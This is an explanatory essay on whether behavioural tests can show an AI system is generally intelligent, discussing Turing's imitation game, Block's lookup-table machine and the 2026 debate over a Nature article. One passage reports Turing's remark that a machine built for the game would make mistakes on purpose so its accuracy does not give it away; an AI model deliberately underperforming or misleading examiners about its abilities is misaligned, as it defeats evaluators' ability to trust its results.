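# Can behavioural tests establish that an AI system is generally intelligent without knowledge of its inner workings?

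## What does it mean to judge intelligence by behaviour alone?

A behavioural test of intelligence uses only what a system does in response to inputs, such as its side of a conversation, its exam answers or its play in a game. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since 1950 over whether such a test could show that a machine is intelligent, though for most of that time the machines were hypothetical. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues claimed in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature, that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already have general intelligence. In this debate, general intelligence means competence across many kinds of cognitive task, including unfamiliar ones, rather than skill at one task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the same competence in a machine. The four authors relied on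 what the models do. They saw no need to examine the models' internals, the processes and representations that turn inputs into outputs, because we judge other people to be intelligent without examining their brains. Critics answered that a process without intelligence can produce the same behaviour, so judging the models requires finding out how they produce theirs.

A small case makes the disagreement easier to see. Three candidates sit an exam in multiplying four-digit numbers. The examiner asks for 4,729 × 6,183, and all three write 29,239,407. They get every other item right as well. The reckoner learned long multiplication at school and applies it. The memoriser knows no method but has learned by heart a table of all 81 million products of two four-digit numbers, and recites the entry. The listener wears an earpiece, through which a friend with a calculator reads out the answers. (No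 person could learn that table, though a cheap memory stick could hold it.)

Three candidates could give identical answers to a test on multiplying four-digit numbers even if one works them out, one has memorised a table of products, and one hears them from a friend over the phone. If the test moved to five-digit numbers, the first would carry on a little more slowly, the second would have no answers to recite, and the third would manage for as long as the friend stayed on the line. Whether these differences matter depends on what the examiner wants to know. An office that needs only products of four-digit numbers could hire any of the three, but a teacher who wants to know who can multiply would pass only the first. If a wrong product turns up in the office's accounts, whoever traces the error will need to know how the candidate got the answer in order to decide whether to look for a slip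 in the working, a misprint in the table or a bad phone line.

### Three questions in one

People who argue about machine intelligence often treat three questions as one: whether intelligence is nothing but a capacity to behave in certain ways, whether behaviour can be sufficient evidence of intelligence, and whether we need to know a system's inner workings for other purposes, such as explaining its decisions or making sure it is safe. An answer to one does not settle the others. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, usefully separates the first two, the nature of intelligence and the problem of detecting it. A doctor may diagnose measles from spots, even though the spots are not the disease. Similarly, a teacher may believe that multiplying consists in carrying out a method, and still feel sure, after asking a pupil enough varied questions, that the pupil has one.

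The distinction gets lost easily. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, a reply to the Nature comment, describes intelligence as "an inner state that makes discernment possible" and complains that functionalists merely collect evidence suggesting intelligence. One can accept the description and reject the complaint, because behaviour might be excellent evidence of an inner state. Functionalism is in any case not a policy about evidence. It belongs with two other views about what intelligence, or the mind in general, is:

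- Behaviourism about intelligence is the view that to be intelligent is nothing more than to have certain behavioural dispositions or capacities.
- Functionalism is the view that what makes something a given mental state is its causal role among inputs, outputs and other internal states, whatever the system is made of.
- Psychologism, as Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, used the word in 1981, is the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it.

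Block's psychologism is a stronger claim than the multiplication exam suggests. He held that two systems could match in all their actual and potential behaviour, yet only one of them be intelligent. The memoriser and the reckoner do not match in this way, because they would answer differently when given five-digit numbers. A behaviourist can therefore consistently say that the memoriser lacks the reckoner's ability.

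Behaviourism does not solve the problem of evidence either. Even if an ability is only a capacity to give right answers, an exam samples only some of those answers. Maguire, Moser and Maguire give a short proof in *A clarification on Turing's test and its implications for machine intelligence*. An observer puts any finite number of questions to a closed box, then declares whether it computes a certain function. Suppose she accepts the box. A second box could give the same replies on every input except one she never tried, where its reply is wrong. She would put the same questions to the second box, get the same replies and wrongly accept it. A patient examiner could check all 81 million four-digit products, but multiplication in general has infinitely many cases. The proof rules out certainty but not strong evidence. Maguire and his co-authors think that a test can justify very high confidence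 when there is no easy way to pass it without mastering the subject, which is why examiners keep the questions secret and vary them.

Whether a system is conscious is a separate question from whether it can solve problems. The mathematician Alan Turing, whose paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) began the modern debate, thought he could address the second question without first resolving the mysteries of consciousness.

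### How a language model comes about

A large language model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic units loosely modelled on brain cells. To train one, developers split a vast quantity of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of this text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how strongly one unit acts on another, to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this step an enormous number of times. Developers usually then train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings, or problems whose solutions a program can check. When somebody uses the finished model, the weights stay fixed, and the user's text produces intermediate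 values, called activations, from which the network computes the next token. Developers can state the training procedure exactly because they wrote it, but they did not write the weights it produces. If the model multiplies two four-digit numbers correctly, the procedure alone does not reveal whether the weights contain something like the reckoner's method, the memoriser's table, or a mixture of both. A 2025 Irish Times article describes this situation in its title, *Not even generative AI's developers fully understand how their models work*. Turing expected the same of any learning machine. He wrote that its teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on ...", though still able to predict some of its behaviour.

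### What an examiner may have to go on

An examiner who does not know a system's inner workings may still know a good deal about it.

| Evidence | In the multiplication exam | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | The products on the answer sheet | The final text of each reply |
| Answers with timing, errors and reasoning text | Minutes per item, kinds of slip, rough working | Response times, patterns of error, the chain of thought (reasoning text that a model writes before its answer) |
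| Provenance | Schooling, a search for earpieces, whether the questions leaked | What the developers trained the model on and for |
| Internals | What goes on in the candidate's head | Weights and activations |

Only the bottom row is knowledge of inner workings. Provenance, meaning how a system came to be, is neither behaviour nor internals. A strictly behavioural test therefore can't use it, but an examiner who only lacks knowledge of the internals can.

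The middle rows help a good deal in telling the three apart. A reckoner who slips tends to forget a carry, which puts a single digit out by one, and needs longer for 4,729 × 6,183 than for 2,000 × 3,000. The memoriser should find both equally easy. The listener's mistakes will sound like the right answer, such as fifty for fifteen. None of these signs is conclusive, because a clever accomplice can also read out false starts and rough working, but a search at the door would guard against that. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made roughly this point in a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about the Nature article. He argued that when we credit a person with intelligence, we rely on knowing that a human being produced the answers, ideally one without a phone, and that it is not biased to treat the same answers differently when we know they came about in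 another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes a similar case from the philosopher James Moor: if a machine does well in conversation and we then learn that a person behind the scenes was running it by remote control, we have to reassess. Like the listener, that machine gets its answers from someone else, and we can learn this fact about the set-up without examining the machine's program.

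AI auditors classify evidence in other ways, and their terms vary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability only to query a model and read its outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of internals, such as some activations. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access instead means logs, prompts and records of tool use, without internals, and white-box access covers both weights and training data. That grouping suits accident investigators, since the model's owner typically holds both, but it is less useful for deciding whether behaviour suffices, because it merges two kinds of evidence that a critic of behavioural tests might ask for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts training data, documentation and similar material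 in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. It also reports that companies rarely if ever give evaluators training data, chains of thought or internals. An outsider judging a commercial model by its behaviour therefore often has only the evidence in the top row of the table, and would have to ask the company for both provenance and weights.

### The imitation game

In Turing's test, the examiner judges from text and the time it takes to arrive. Turing introduced the test as a game for three people. A man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator sits in another, and they communicate by teleprinter so that the interrogator can't hear their voices. The interrogator knows the two only as X and Y and has to work out which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will decide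 wrongly as often when a machine takes the man's part.

Turing put this question in place of "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He thought that settling the older question by how people ordinarily use the words would amount to holding an opinion poll. The game also has the advantage of separating intellectual capacities from physical ones, since a machine loses nothing by having no skin or voice. Some readers have inferred that the machine must pass for a woman. The Stanford Encyclopedia follows the more common view that it must pass for a human being of either sex, and later in the paper Turing himself gives the woman's part to a man. On that view, the original game still shows how often interrogators go wrong when both players are human.

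One of Turing's sample exchanges is relevant to the multiplication exam. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the player pauses for about thirty seconds and replies 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721, and a person who forgot to carry a one into the hundreds column would make the same mistake. Turing explains that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose, because accuracy would give it away. An examiner can therefore learn much less from the timing and errors of a candidate trying to pass for someone else than from those of an honest one.

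Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. These figures are part of his prediction, though people often quote them as a pass mark. One can lengthen the conversation or choose shrewder interrogators without changing the test. Turing was much more cautious about a contest with no questions barred. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* recounts a 1952 BBC broadcast in which he thought that a machine would need "at least 100 years". The programs of the year 2000 fell far short of even the five-minute standard, and Rapaport notes that it is disputed whether language models have since passed.

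Scholars also disagree about what success in the game would mean. In a later essay, Block took Turing to be offering a behaviourist definition of intelligence, as have some of Turing's biographers and critics. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing Turing's paper in a 2004 collection, found no support for this reading in the text. Turing called the game a criterion, and he granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but still lose because it is so unlike what a person does. Thinking therefore cannot be defined as winning the game. In the 1952 broadcast, Turing said he did not want to give a definition.

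That leaves at least two weaker readings. Playing the game well enough might be sufficient for thinking, or it might be evidence that makes intelligence more probable, with longer games and more expert interrogators making the evidence stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia favours the evidential reading, which fits ordinary testing best. But Turing called the question "Can machines think?" meaningless, and if it is, it is hard to say what success would be evidence of. Rapaport takes Turing's remark literally and reads the test as an account of how people come to treat something as intelligent, whatever intelligence really is.

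What a critic has to show depends on whether the test is read as a definition of thinking or as evidence of it. One conceivable machine that plays perfectly without thinking is enough to refute the definition, even if no such machine could fit in the universe. Copeland replies on Turing's behalf that Turing needed the link between playing well and thinking to hold only in the actual world. To challenge the evidential reading, a critic has to show that people are likely to build unintelligent machines that pass the test.

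## Why would behaviour be enough, when we never look inside other people's heads?

In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied in his 1950 paper on the imitation game. He wrote that, taken strictly, Jefferson's demand means the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and by the same reasoning the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. In ordinary life we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and Turing expected most of Jefferson's supporters to abandon their argument rather than doubt that other people have minds.

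Turing also described the kind of evidence that ordinarily satisfies us. An examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in its first line. The writer answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the writer replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing noted that teachers use oral examinations like this to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He did not think Jefferson would still call a machine an easy contrivance if it could keep up such answers.

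Jefferson was talking partly about feelings, but the reply applies equally to someone who doubts only the machine's intelligence. It works well against a critic who demands certainty, but less well against one who asks for good evidence and thinks behaviour is only part of it. John Stuart Mill argued in the nineteenth century that each of us may credit other people with minds because they behave as we do and also have bodies like ours. A machine that talks like a person behaves like us but doesn't have a similar body. How much the comparison with other people supports the machine's intelligence therefore depends on how much of our evidence about people comes from their similar bodies and brains, and much of the dispute of 2026 is about this question.

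### The argument in Nature

Chen and colleagues rest their case on the same comparison with other people. One can set it out in five steps:

1. Human beings have general intelligence.
2. To have it is to have enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability, where clear cases such as human beings fix what counts as enough.
3. We judge whether a person has it from behaviour, without examining the brain.
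4. Large language models now show behaviour of the same kind, and more of it than we ask of any one person.
5. The same evidence should count for as much in a machine as in a person.

It follows that the models have general intelligence too. The authors assume the first step and set aside the view that general intelligence does not exist even in people. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short blog reply, partly supports that view by describing human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of loosely related abilities. Its answer to the question in the Nature title is therefore yes in one sense and no in another.

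For the second step, breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means strong performance within them. A pocket calculator has depth without breadth. The authors give no exact threshold because they think any threshold would be arbitrary. They compare general intelligence to other concepts that we apply confidently in clear cases without knowing where the boundary is. According to an account of the article by Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, they also say that a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every field, work like a human brain or surpass humans. No person is perfect or an expert in every field either.

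The paper sorts the evidence into three increasingly demanding tiers. The first, named after Turing's test, requires basic literacy and the ability to hold an adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. According to the paper, the best models have reached the first two tiers, and very few people reach the third. In a passage that Daily Nous quotes, the paper adds that no single test is conclusive but that evidence accumulates, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

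We judge other people's intelligence by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the available evidence. When a colleague answers a wide range of hard questions well, we infer that she is intelligent because intelligence explains her answers better than luck does. The case for calling AI models generally intelligent rests on the same inference.

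The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, attacks the second step. He argues that a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove he has found gold, because pyrite satisfies it too. Likewise, a definition of intelligence that a mere simulation would satisfy can't show that a machine is intelligent. The authors can reply that they started from clear cases rather than a definition, as people did with gold long before anyone knew its chemistry. But the samples of gold turned out to share an atomic structure that nobody could see and that pyrite lacks. If human beings are the standard samples of intelligence, what makes them intelligent might likewise be something about their inner processes. To rule this out, the authors also need the claim, which Feser quotes from their article, that intelligence is "a functional property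 that can be realized in different substrates".

### What do the models supposedly lack?

Chen and colleagues answer several objections that language models lack some human feature. They usually reply by describing someone or something that lacks the feature but that we would still call intelligent. They argue that a body isn't necessary, because we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio. Setting one's own goals isn't necessary either, because the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent if it gave right answers to whatever people asked. In their view, stating falsehoods confidently doesn't rule out intelligence, since people have false memories. Nor does needing far more text than a child hears, since a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength plays as well as one who took a single year.

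Readers at Daily Nous found some of these replies too hasty. Daniel Story pointed out that the article starts from the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and then calls it bias to include tasks that involve movement. Will Conner suspected that the article conflates "intelligent" with "generally intelligent", since the alien on the radio may well be intelligent without being generally intelligent. On goals, a commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion of the article on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, argued that in a really new situation nobody has specified the task, so a system that can't work out what is worth doing lacks part of what makes intelligence general. That seems a fair point about generality, but it concerns what the system can do, so an examiner could test for it by observation.

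The reply about world models matters more to the question of internals. Critics say that a language model has no internal representation of the physical world and therefore can't really understand what it writes about. The authors answer that a world model requires "only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". On this view, a system that reliably says what would happen if somebody tipped a glass has a model of the glass, so the requirement concerns the system's answers rather than its internals. Critics who meant an actual structure inside the system will feel that the authors have changed the subject. Ali Hasan complained at Daily Nous that they do not address John Searle's argument that a system could produce all the right answers by following rules without understanding any of them.

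The best-known objection is that language models are "stochastic parrots". Johnson describes this as the claim that they merely recombine patterns from their training data without genuine understanding, and so must fail on truly new problems. Only the last part is a prediction about behaviour, and the case in Nature is evidence against it. Alfredo Vannacci, a critic who summarises that case fairly in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, says its evidence includes models solving new mathematical problems and transferring skills between distant fields.

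One commenter at Leiter Reports thought the paper had dismissed the parrot charge too lightly. He wrote that models can only interpolate, that is, fill in between examples they have seen, though he added that most human work, including science, is interpolation as well. Another commenter doubted that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation helps. A network treats each input as a point in a space with very many dimensions, where nearly every new input lies outside the region that the training examples span. By that measure, almost everything a network does with new material is extrapolation. For language models, nobody can say exactly how the training text is distributed. If the prediction of failure is dropped, all that remains of the parrot charge is the claim that models lack genuine understanding, and its defenders then have to say what else would follow from that lack.

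### The same answers from different candidates

Tim Maudlin disputes the fifth step. He agrees that we judge intelligence from behaviour by inference to the best explanation, but he says such an inference must use all the available information, which for other people includes the fact that they are human. In his comment at Daily Nous he compares this to judging whether a piece of fruit was grown. In a grocery shop a glance is usually enough. It would not be enough if he knew that many people had spent a long time making objects that only look like fruit, and that some of these might be on the shelf, even if the apple in front of him looked exactly the same. Engineers have spent years making systems that produce human-like text, so he thinks we should treat that text with similar care.

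Maudlin would find the inference much more plausible for an alien, even one made of silicon, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. Turing also had a particular history in mind. According to *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), he expected success from "child machines", learning machines that people would raise and teach much as they raise children. Today's language models can hold similar conversations, but they were developed differently.

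It is hard to dispute that we should use all the evidence. It is less clear what this implies about a particular machine, because the fact that engineers built it is not in itself a reason to deny that it is intelligent. That fact matters if it makes some other explanation of the behaviour more likely, just as the trade in false fruit makes it more likely that something that looks like fruit is fake. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, shows how large the effect can be. All the numbers below are invented.

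Suppose that 100 systems take a test. Fifty have the ability the test is meant to measure, and fifty rely on a shortcut that lets them get items right without it. A system with the ability passes with probability 0.9, and a system with the shortcut passes with probability 0.1. We should expect 45 passes from the first group and 5 from the second, so a system that passes has the ability with probability 45/50, or 90 per cent. Now suppose that the test items were in the training data. Systems with the ability still pass with probability 0.9, but the others can often pass by remembering the items, so their probability of passing rises to 0.8. We should now expect 45 passes from the first group and 40 from the second, so a system that passes has the ability with probability 45/85, or about 53 per cent, barely more than the 50 per cent we started with.

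The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance of a pass with the ability ÷ chance of a pass with the shortcut)

A pass on fresh items multiplies the odds by 9, and a pass on leaked items by only 1.125. Matching one pass on fresh items would take nineteen passes on leaked ones, even if those passes were independent. They probably aren't, since a system that remembers one leaked test may well remember the next. The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. Someone who thinks a machine has only a 10 per cent chance of having the ability should move to 50 per cent after one pass on fresh items and to 90 per cent after two independent ones. One pass on leaked items should move the same person only to about 11 per cent.

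The leak doesn't change what the ability is in any of these cases. A pupil who saw the questions beforehand may multiply perfectly well, but the examiner can't tell from that paper. Where a system's answers came from therefore affects how much its behaviour proves, but isn't part of what intelligence is. The demand to treat machines and people alike could mean drawing the same conclusion from the same score, or applying the same rule of inference to whatever we know in each case. A perfect paper in four-digit multiplication is strong evidence that a person can multiply, because no real person could memorise a table of all the answers. It is much weaker evidence about a computer that might hold such a table, so it isn't unfair to draw different conclusions from the same score.

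Maudlin's objection is therefore sound, but how much it weakens the evidence depends on the behaviour. Training on human text could easily explain fluent small talk from a system with little ability, but that training alone less easily explains a correct proof that no text contains. But when another commenter asked Maudlin whether any performance, however good, could convince him on its own, he said no and cited the lookup-table machine, an imaginary program that finds each of its replies in a stored list. That machine shows that good answers without intelligence are conceivable. To lower the probability that a real system is intelligent, one also has to show that the system is likely to work in some such way.

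### Does the training already explain the behaviour?

In another reply to the Nature article, the letter *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes to be judged by their output. He thinks only people are black boxes, because we formed the concept of intelligence from the human case, do not fully know how the human mind works, and have no other explanation of what people say and do. He claims that we do have a rival explanation for what language models produce. Engineers built them to predict tokens by statistical optimisation, and he thinks this mechanism is enough to account for their output without any mention of intelligence. He allows that artificial general intelligence is possible, but says that establishing it would require showing that a system's cognitive behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism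 can account for.

The weak point is the phrase "known mechanism". We know the training procedure in detail, but we cannot tell from it whether the finished network works more like the reckoner or the memoriser of the multiplication exam. A year before the Nature exchange, *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) made this point with a joke about evolution. If language models are "just next-token predictors", then people are "just next-child producers", since natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. A simple objective can produce a complicated system, because the system may develop many kinds of capacities that serve the objective.

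Hussain and colleagues concede that the comparison with evolution is imperfect. The world in which human beings evolved was probably richer than a collection of online text, and may have done more to encourage thinking. But people with purposes wrote most of that text, so a network that captured something of their purposes would predict it better. Hussain and colleagues also point out that models now usually get further training after they learn to predict the next token, so it is often wrong to say that they have learned only to do that, although the first stage still uses most of the data and computing power. These points show that the training objective leaves open whether a model thinks, and Hussain and colleagues do not claim that it does. What a model has learned is an empirical question, and researchers who look inside models have some findings on it.

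Vannacci anticipates part of this reply. In his longer Italian statement he grants that it is often hard to retrace the steps behind a particular output, but says that a system whose architecture and objective we know is complex rather than mysterious. That is true in the sense that nothing beyond physics happens in a computer. But then his standard of proof looks impossible to meet, because everything a model writes results from its weights and its input, so nothing it wrote could exceed its mechanism. The same presumably holds of people and their brains. If neuroscientists give a complete account of how a brain produces speech, few of us will conclude that its owner was never intelligent. A mechanistic explanation is a reason to deny intelligence only if the mechanism is of an unintelligent kind, like the memoriser's table, and Vannacci has not shown that language models work that way.

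Feser thinks he can show that computers only simulate intelligence, and he denies that this is an inference to the best explanation. He compares it to our knowledge that the magicians Penn and Teller only simulate magic. We know this because they use sleight of hand, which could never be more than a simulation, and nobody treats it as a hypothesis that best fits the evidence of their show. In his view, we know the same about computers because they respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. He concludes that more data will only make the illusion more convincing.

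Feser's analogy with stage magic does not establish his conclusion by itself. Everyone already agrees that sleight of hand isn't magic, but the two sides dispute whether a process that works on the form of symbols can amount to intelligence. A reader on Feser's blog also objected that other people's words reach us only as sounds and marks, yet children learn what they mean. Feser may have an answer, and he refers to a book in which he develops the argument.

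### Scores and flexibility

A third published criticism concerns the tests. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* is the psychologist Gary Marcus's longer version of a reply to Nature that he wrote with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. They argue that general intelligence originally meant robust and flexible competence in new situations, and that Chen and colleagues have quietly replaced this with high scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items. Developers have strong financial reasons to train models on such items or on close imitations. As a result, the critics say, models do better on the tests than in real settings that differ only slightly from them. In terms of the invented example, they think the figure for the shortcut is usually nearer to 0.8 than to 0.1.

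This is a serious objection to particular behavioural tests, but not to behavioural testing in general, since one can observe whether a system copes with unfamiliar situations, recovers from its mistakes and stays reliable over a long task. Marcus and his co-authors also make a deeper claim that similar behaviour can come from different processes, so behaviour alone can't reveal whether the process behind it supports judgement or reliable generalisation. Their examples don't quite support this claim. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures were new to them. The critics say that this does not imply flexible reasoning beyond the trained context. They are presumably right, but one would find that out by giving the pigeons other tasks, which is also a behavioural test.

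The critics' main example is a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold a verdict, while the models tended to give a confident one. The critics conclude that the similar ratings hid a difference in how the models and people reached their judgements. That may be right, but the researchers found the difference in the responses, without examining the inner workings of either. The study is good evidence against relying on final ratings alone, and it supports asking more searching questions at least as much as it supports examining internals.

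The critics describe current systems as lacking persistent goals, struggling with long chains of reasoning and needing a good deal of human help, but the AI studies they cite date mostly from 2023 to 2025. Later models have done much better on some tests of novelty. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and infer the goals without instructions. This result alone hardly proves general flexibility, but it is the kind of evidence the critics asked for.

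### What would change a sceptic's mind?

Giorgio Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, suspects that no evidence would be enough for some critics. Gilestro, a neurobiologist who works on insects, recounts a 2017 experiment in which bumblebees watched a demonstrator move a ball to a target and learned to do the same for a sugar reward. When the demonstrator was gone, they rolled the nearest ball rather than the more distant one they had seen moved, so they had not simply copied. He says sceptics have responded to each finding like this by insisting that insects are reflexive and that any apparent flexibility is a human projection. He sees the same pattern in the eighteenth-century reception of the poet Phillis Wheatley and in the debate about language models. In each case, observers are already committed to the view that a certain kind of being can't have an ability, so when it does something that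 would count as evidence of that ability in anyone else, they redescribe it as imitation.

Gilestro grants that such a redescription may be right, but it becomes a trap when no possible evidence could overturn it. He therefore asks sceptics to imagine that models keep improving until they match or exceed human experts on new tasks, and to say when they would concede that this is no longer mimicry. A fair answer must meet three conditions. It must be operational, meaning that someone could in principle run the test and measure the outcome. It must be consistent, meaning that the same result would count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. And the sceptic must specify it in advance and accept the result if a system passes.

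| Critic | What would show intelligence | Operational? | Consistent? | Specified in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maudlin | Reason to think that the system works in a way appropriately similar to ours | Not yet | Yes | Yes |
| Vannacci | Behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully account for | No | No, since people might fail it too | Yes |
| Marcus and his co-authors | Reliability under novelty, long-horizon reasoning, goals of the system's own | Largely, but without pass marks | Mostly | Largely |
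| Feser | Nothing that a computer could do | No | Does not arise | Does not arise |

Maudlin admits that neurobiology is very hard and that we do not know how human intelligence works. That is a difficulty for his position, because until we know, nobody can fully check whether a machine works similarly. He can still name facts that would shift his judgement, such as an evolutionary history, so his scepticism responds to evidence, but not to output alone.

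Marcus and his co-authors come closest to meeting the conditions. They take their standard from definitions that go back to 2007, and most of it can be tested. But they set no pass marks, so they can change what counts as passing after seeing the results. When models produced correct proofs of some open problems in mathematics, the three replied, citing the mathematician Terence Tao, that these mostly came from rapid search and recombination of known techniques. They may well be right about the proofs, but human mathematicians also recombine known techniques. The critics would therefore need to say beforehand what would make a proof original enough, and then apply the same standard to people.

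Feser plainly fails the test, though he would deny that it applies to him. He presents his claim as a conceptual one, and someone who argues that a thing is impossible does not have to describe what evidence would show that it had happened. Gilestro treats any conclusion that follows from what an entity is, regardless of what it does, as a sure sign of the trap. That seems too quick. If Feser's argument about symbols and meaning were sound, it would settle the matter however well machines performed. Critics therefore have to answer the argument itself, not just point out that no experiment could refute it.

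Someone can also doubt a performance and easily meet all three conditions. A teacher who knows about the earpiece will not believe that the listener can multiply, however many answers are right. She can say exactly what would convince her (the same score without the earpiece), and she would ask the same of anyone. Her doubt is about how the listener got the answers, but it still leads to a test.

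The condition of consistency rules out more standards than one might expect. When someone at Leiter Reports asked what would persuade a doubter, one answer was a machine that reliably handled every detail of every non-manual job and social interaction. No human could do that. Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs the blog, offered a subtler case. According to him, law professors find that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. His explanation is that the models learn from written opinions, which often omit the judges' real reasons. The observation is about behaviour, even though the explanation is about training data, and a later model could refute it. Deciding cases like a judge fails as a standard of intelligence, because law students are intelligent. Another commenter reasonably concluded that the models' problem here was ignorance.

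People who announce that general intelligence has arrived should also give a criterion. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Chen and colleagues did much better, because their tiers include things that one can check, such as olympiad medals, and at the expert level they ask for more than we ask of most people. They have more difficulty with the remaining condition, that the criterion be set before machines meet it. They published their expert tier in 2026, when by their own account the best models had already reached it, whereas Turing described his game in 1950, long before any machine could play it.

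## Could a machine give all the right answers and have no intelligence?

The lookup-table machine, Maudlin's reason for never relying on performance alone, comes from Block's 1981 paper defending psychologism. Philosophers often call the machine Blockhead. Block first made a behaviourist definition of intelligence as strong as he could, then designed the machine as a counterexample to it.

### From passing a test to having a capacity

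The crudest behaviourist definition equates intelligence with passing Turing's test. Block objected that if the test defines intelligence, it can never be wrong, so nobody could even ask whether a machine had failed it for some irrelevant reason. He also objected that the verdict depends on the judge. Whether a machine thinks can hardly depend on how gullible its judges are, or on how much they dislike an odd style of conversation. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines written in the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, so any sentence with "father" in it might draw a stock reply about fathers. Even so, his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

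Block therefore removed the judge from the test. He granted the behaviourist, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define a "sensible" reply in purely behavioural terms. Intelligence in conversation might then be the disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody ever makes, so a lucky run of good answers would not be enough.

A disposition is roughly a list of conditionals of the form "if the system receives input i, it gives output o". Someone who is paralysed, or who has decided to play dumb, lacks the disposition to reply sensibly but may be highly intelligent. Block therefore spoke of a capacity instead, whose conditionals also mention internal conditions and have the form "if the system is in state s and receives input i, it gives output o". For a person, the state includes working muscles and the wish to answer. The paralysed person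 would reply sensibly if her muscles worked, so she still has the capacity. A strict behaviourist may object that any mention of internal states concedes too much. Block accepted this objection because he meant to show that the definition fails even with the concession.

### A list of conversations

Block's machine has a list of every sensible conversation that people could type in an hour. The list is finite because English has a finite stock of words and people type at a limited speed. A large and clever team of programmers goes through the possible strings of sentences and keeps those in which the second speaker's replies make sense. To make the replies convincing, Block suggests, the programmers could write down what a particular person, such as an Aunt Bertha, would say.

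When the interrogator types a first sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with these three sentences, picks one and types its fourth, and so on for the hour. In a version that needs less storage, the programmers write a tree with a single reply to each thing the interrogator might say at each point. If the interrogator had only ten possible remarks at each turn, a conversation of three turns would need 10 + 100 + 1,000 replies, and each further turn would need ten times as many as the one before.

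This machine replies sensibly to whatever the interrogator types, so it has the capacity that the definition requires. Block thinks that anyone who knows how it works will see that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that a capacity for sensible replies is not enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

The machine resembles the memoriser in the multiplication exam, except that its table covers the whole exam, so no harder question asked within the hour will expose it. Block contrasts it with a two-way radio, which is more like the listener with the earpiece. The radio gives sensible replies only because somebody at the other end hears the questions, so a behaviourist can say that the capacity belongs to that person. With the lookup-table machine, nobody reads the interrogator's questions, and the programmers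 may have died long ago.

### Block's Martians

Block uses a thought experiment to show that psychologism is not a prejudice in favour of human brains. He imagines that we meet Martians whose behaviour is indistinguishable from ours. Psychologists from both planets then discover that the two species think by very different mechanisms, as if two engineers had made different choices at every stage. For example, one species might reason directly in the sentences of its language, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this that the Martians are not intelligent.

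His view requires only that at least one kind of processing rules intelligence out. He doesn't name a kind that every intelligent system must have. He says that the lookup-table machine lacks the necessary "richness" of processing, and admits he can't say much about what this richness is. He doesn't think he needs to, just as we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better one.

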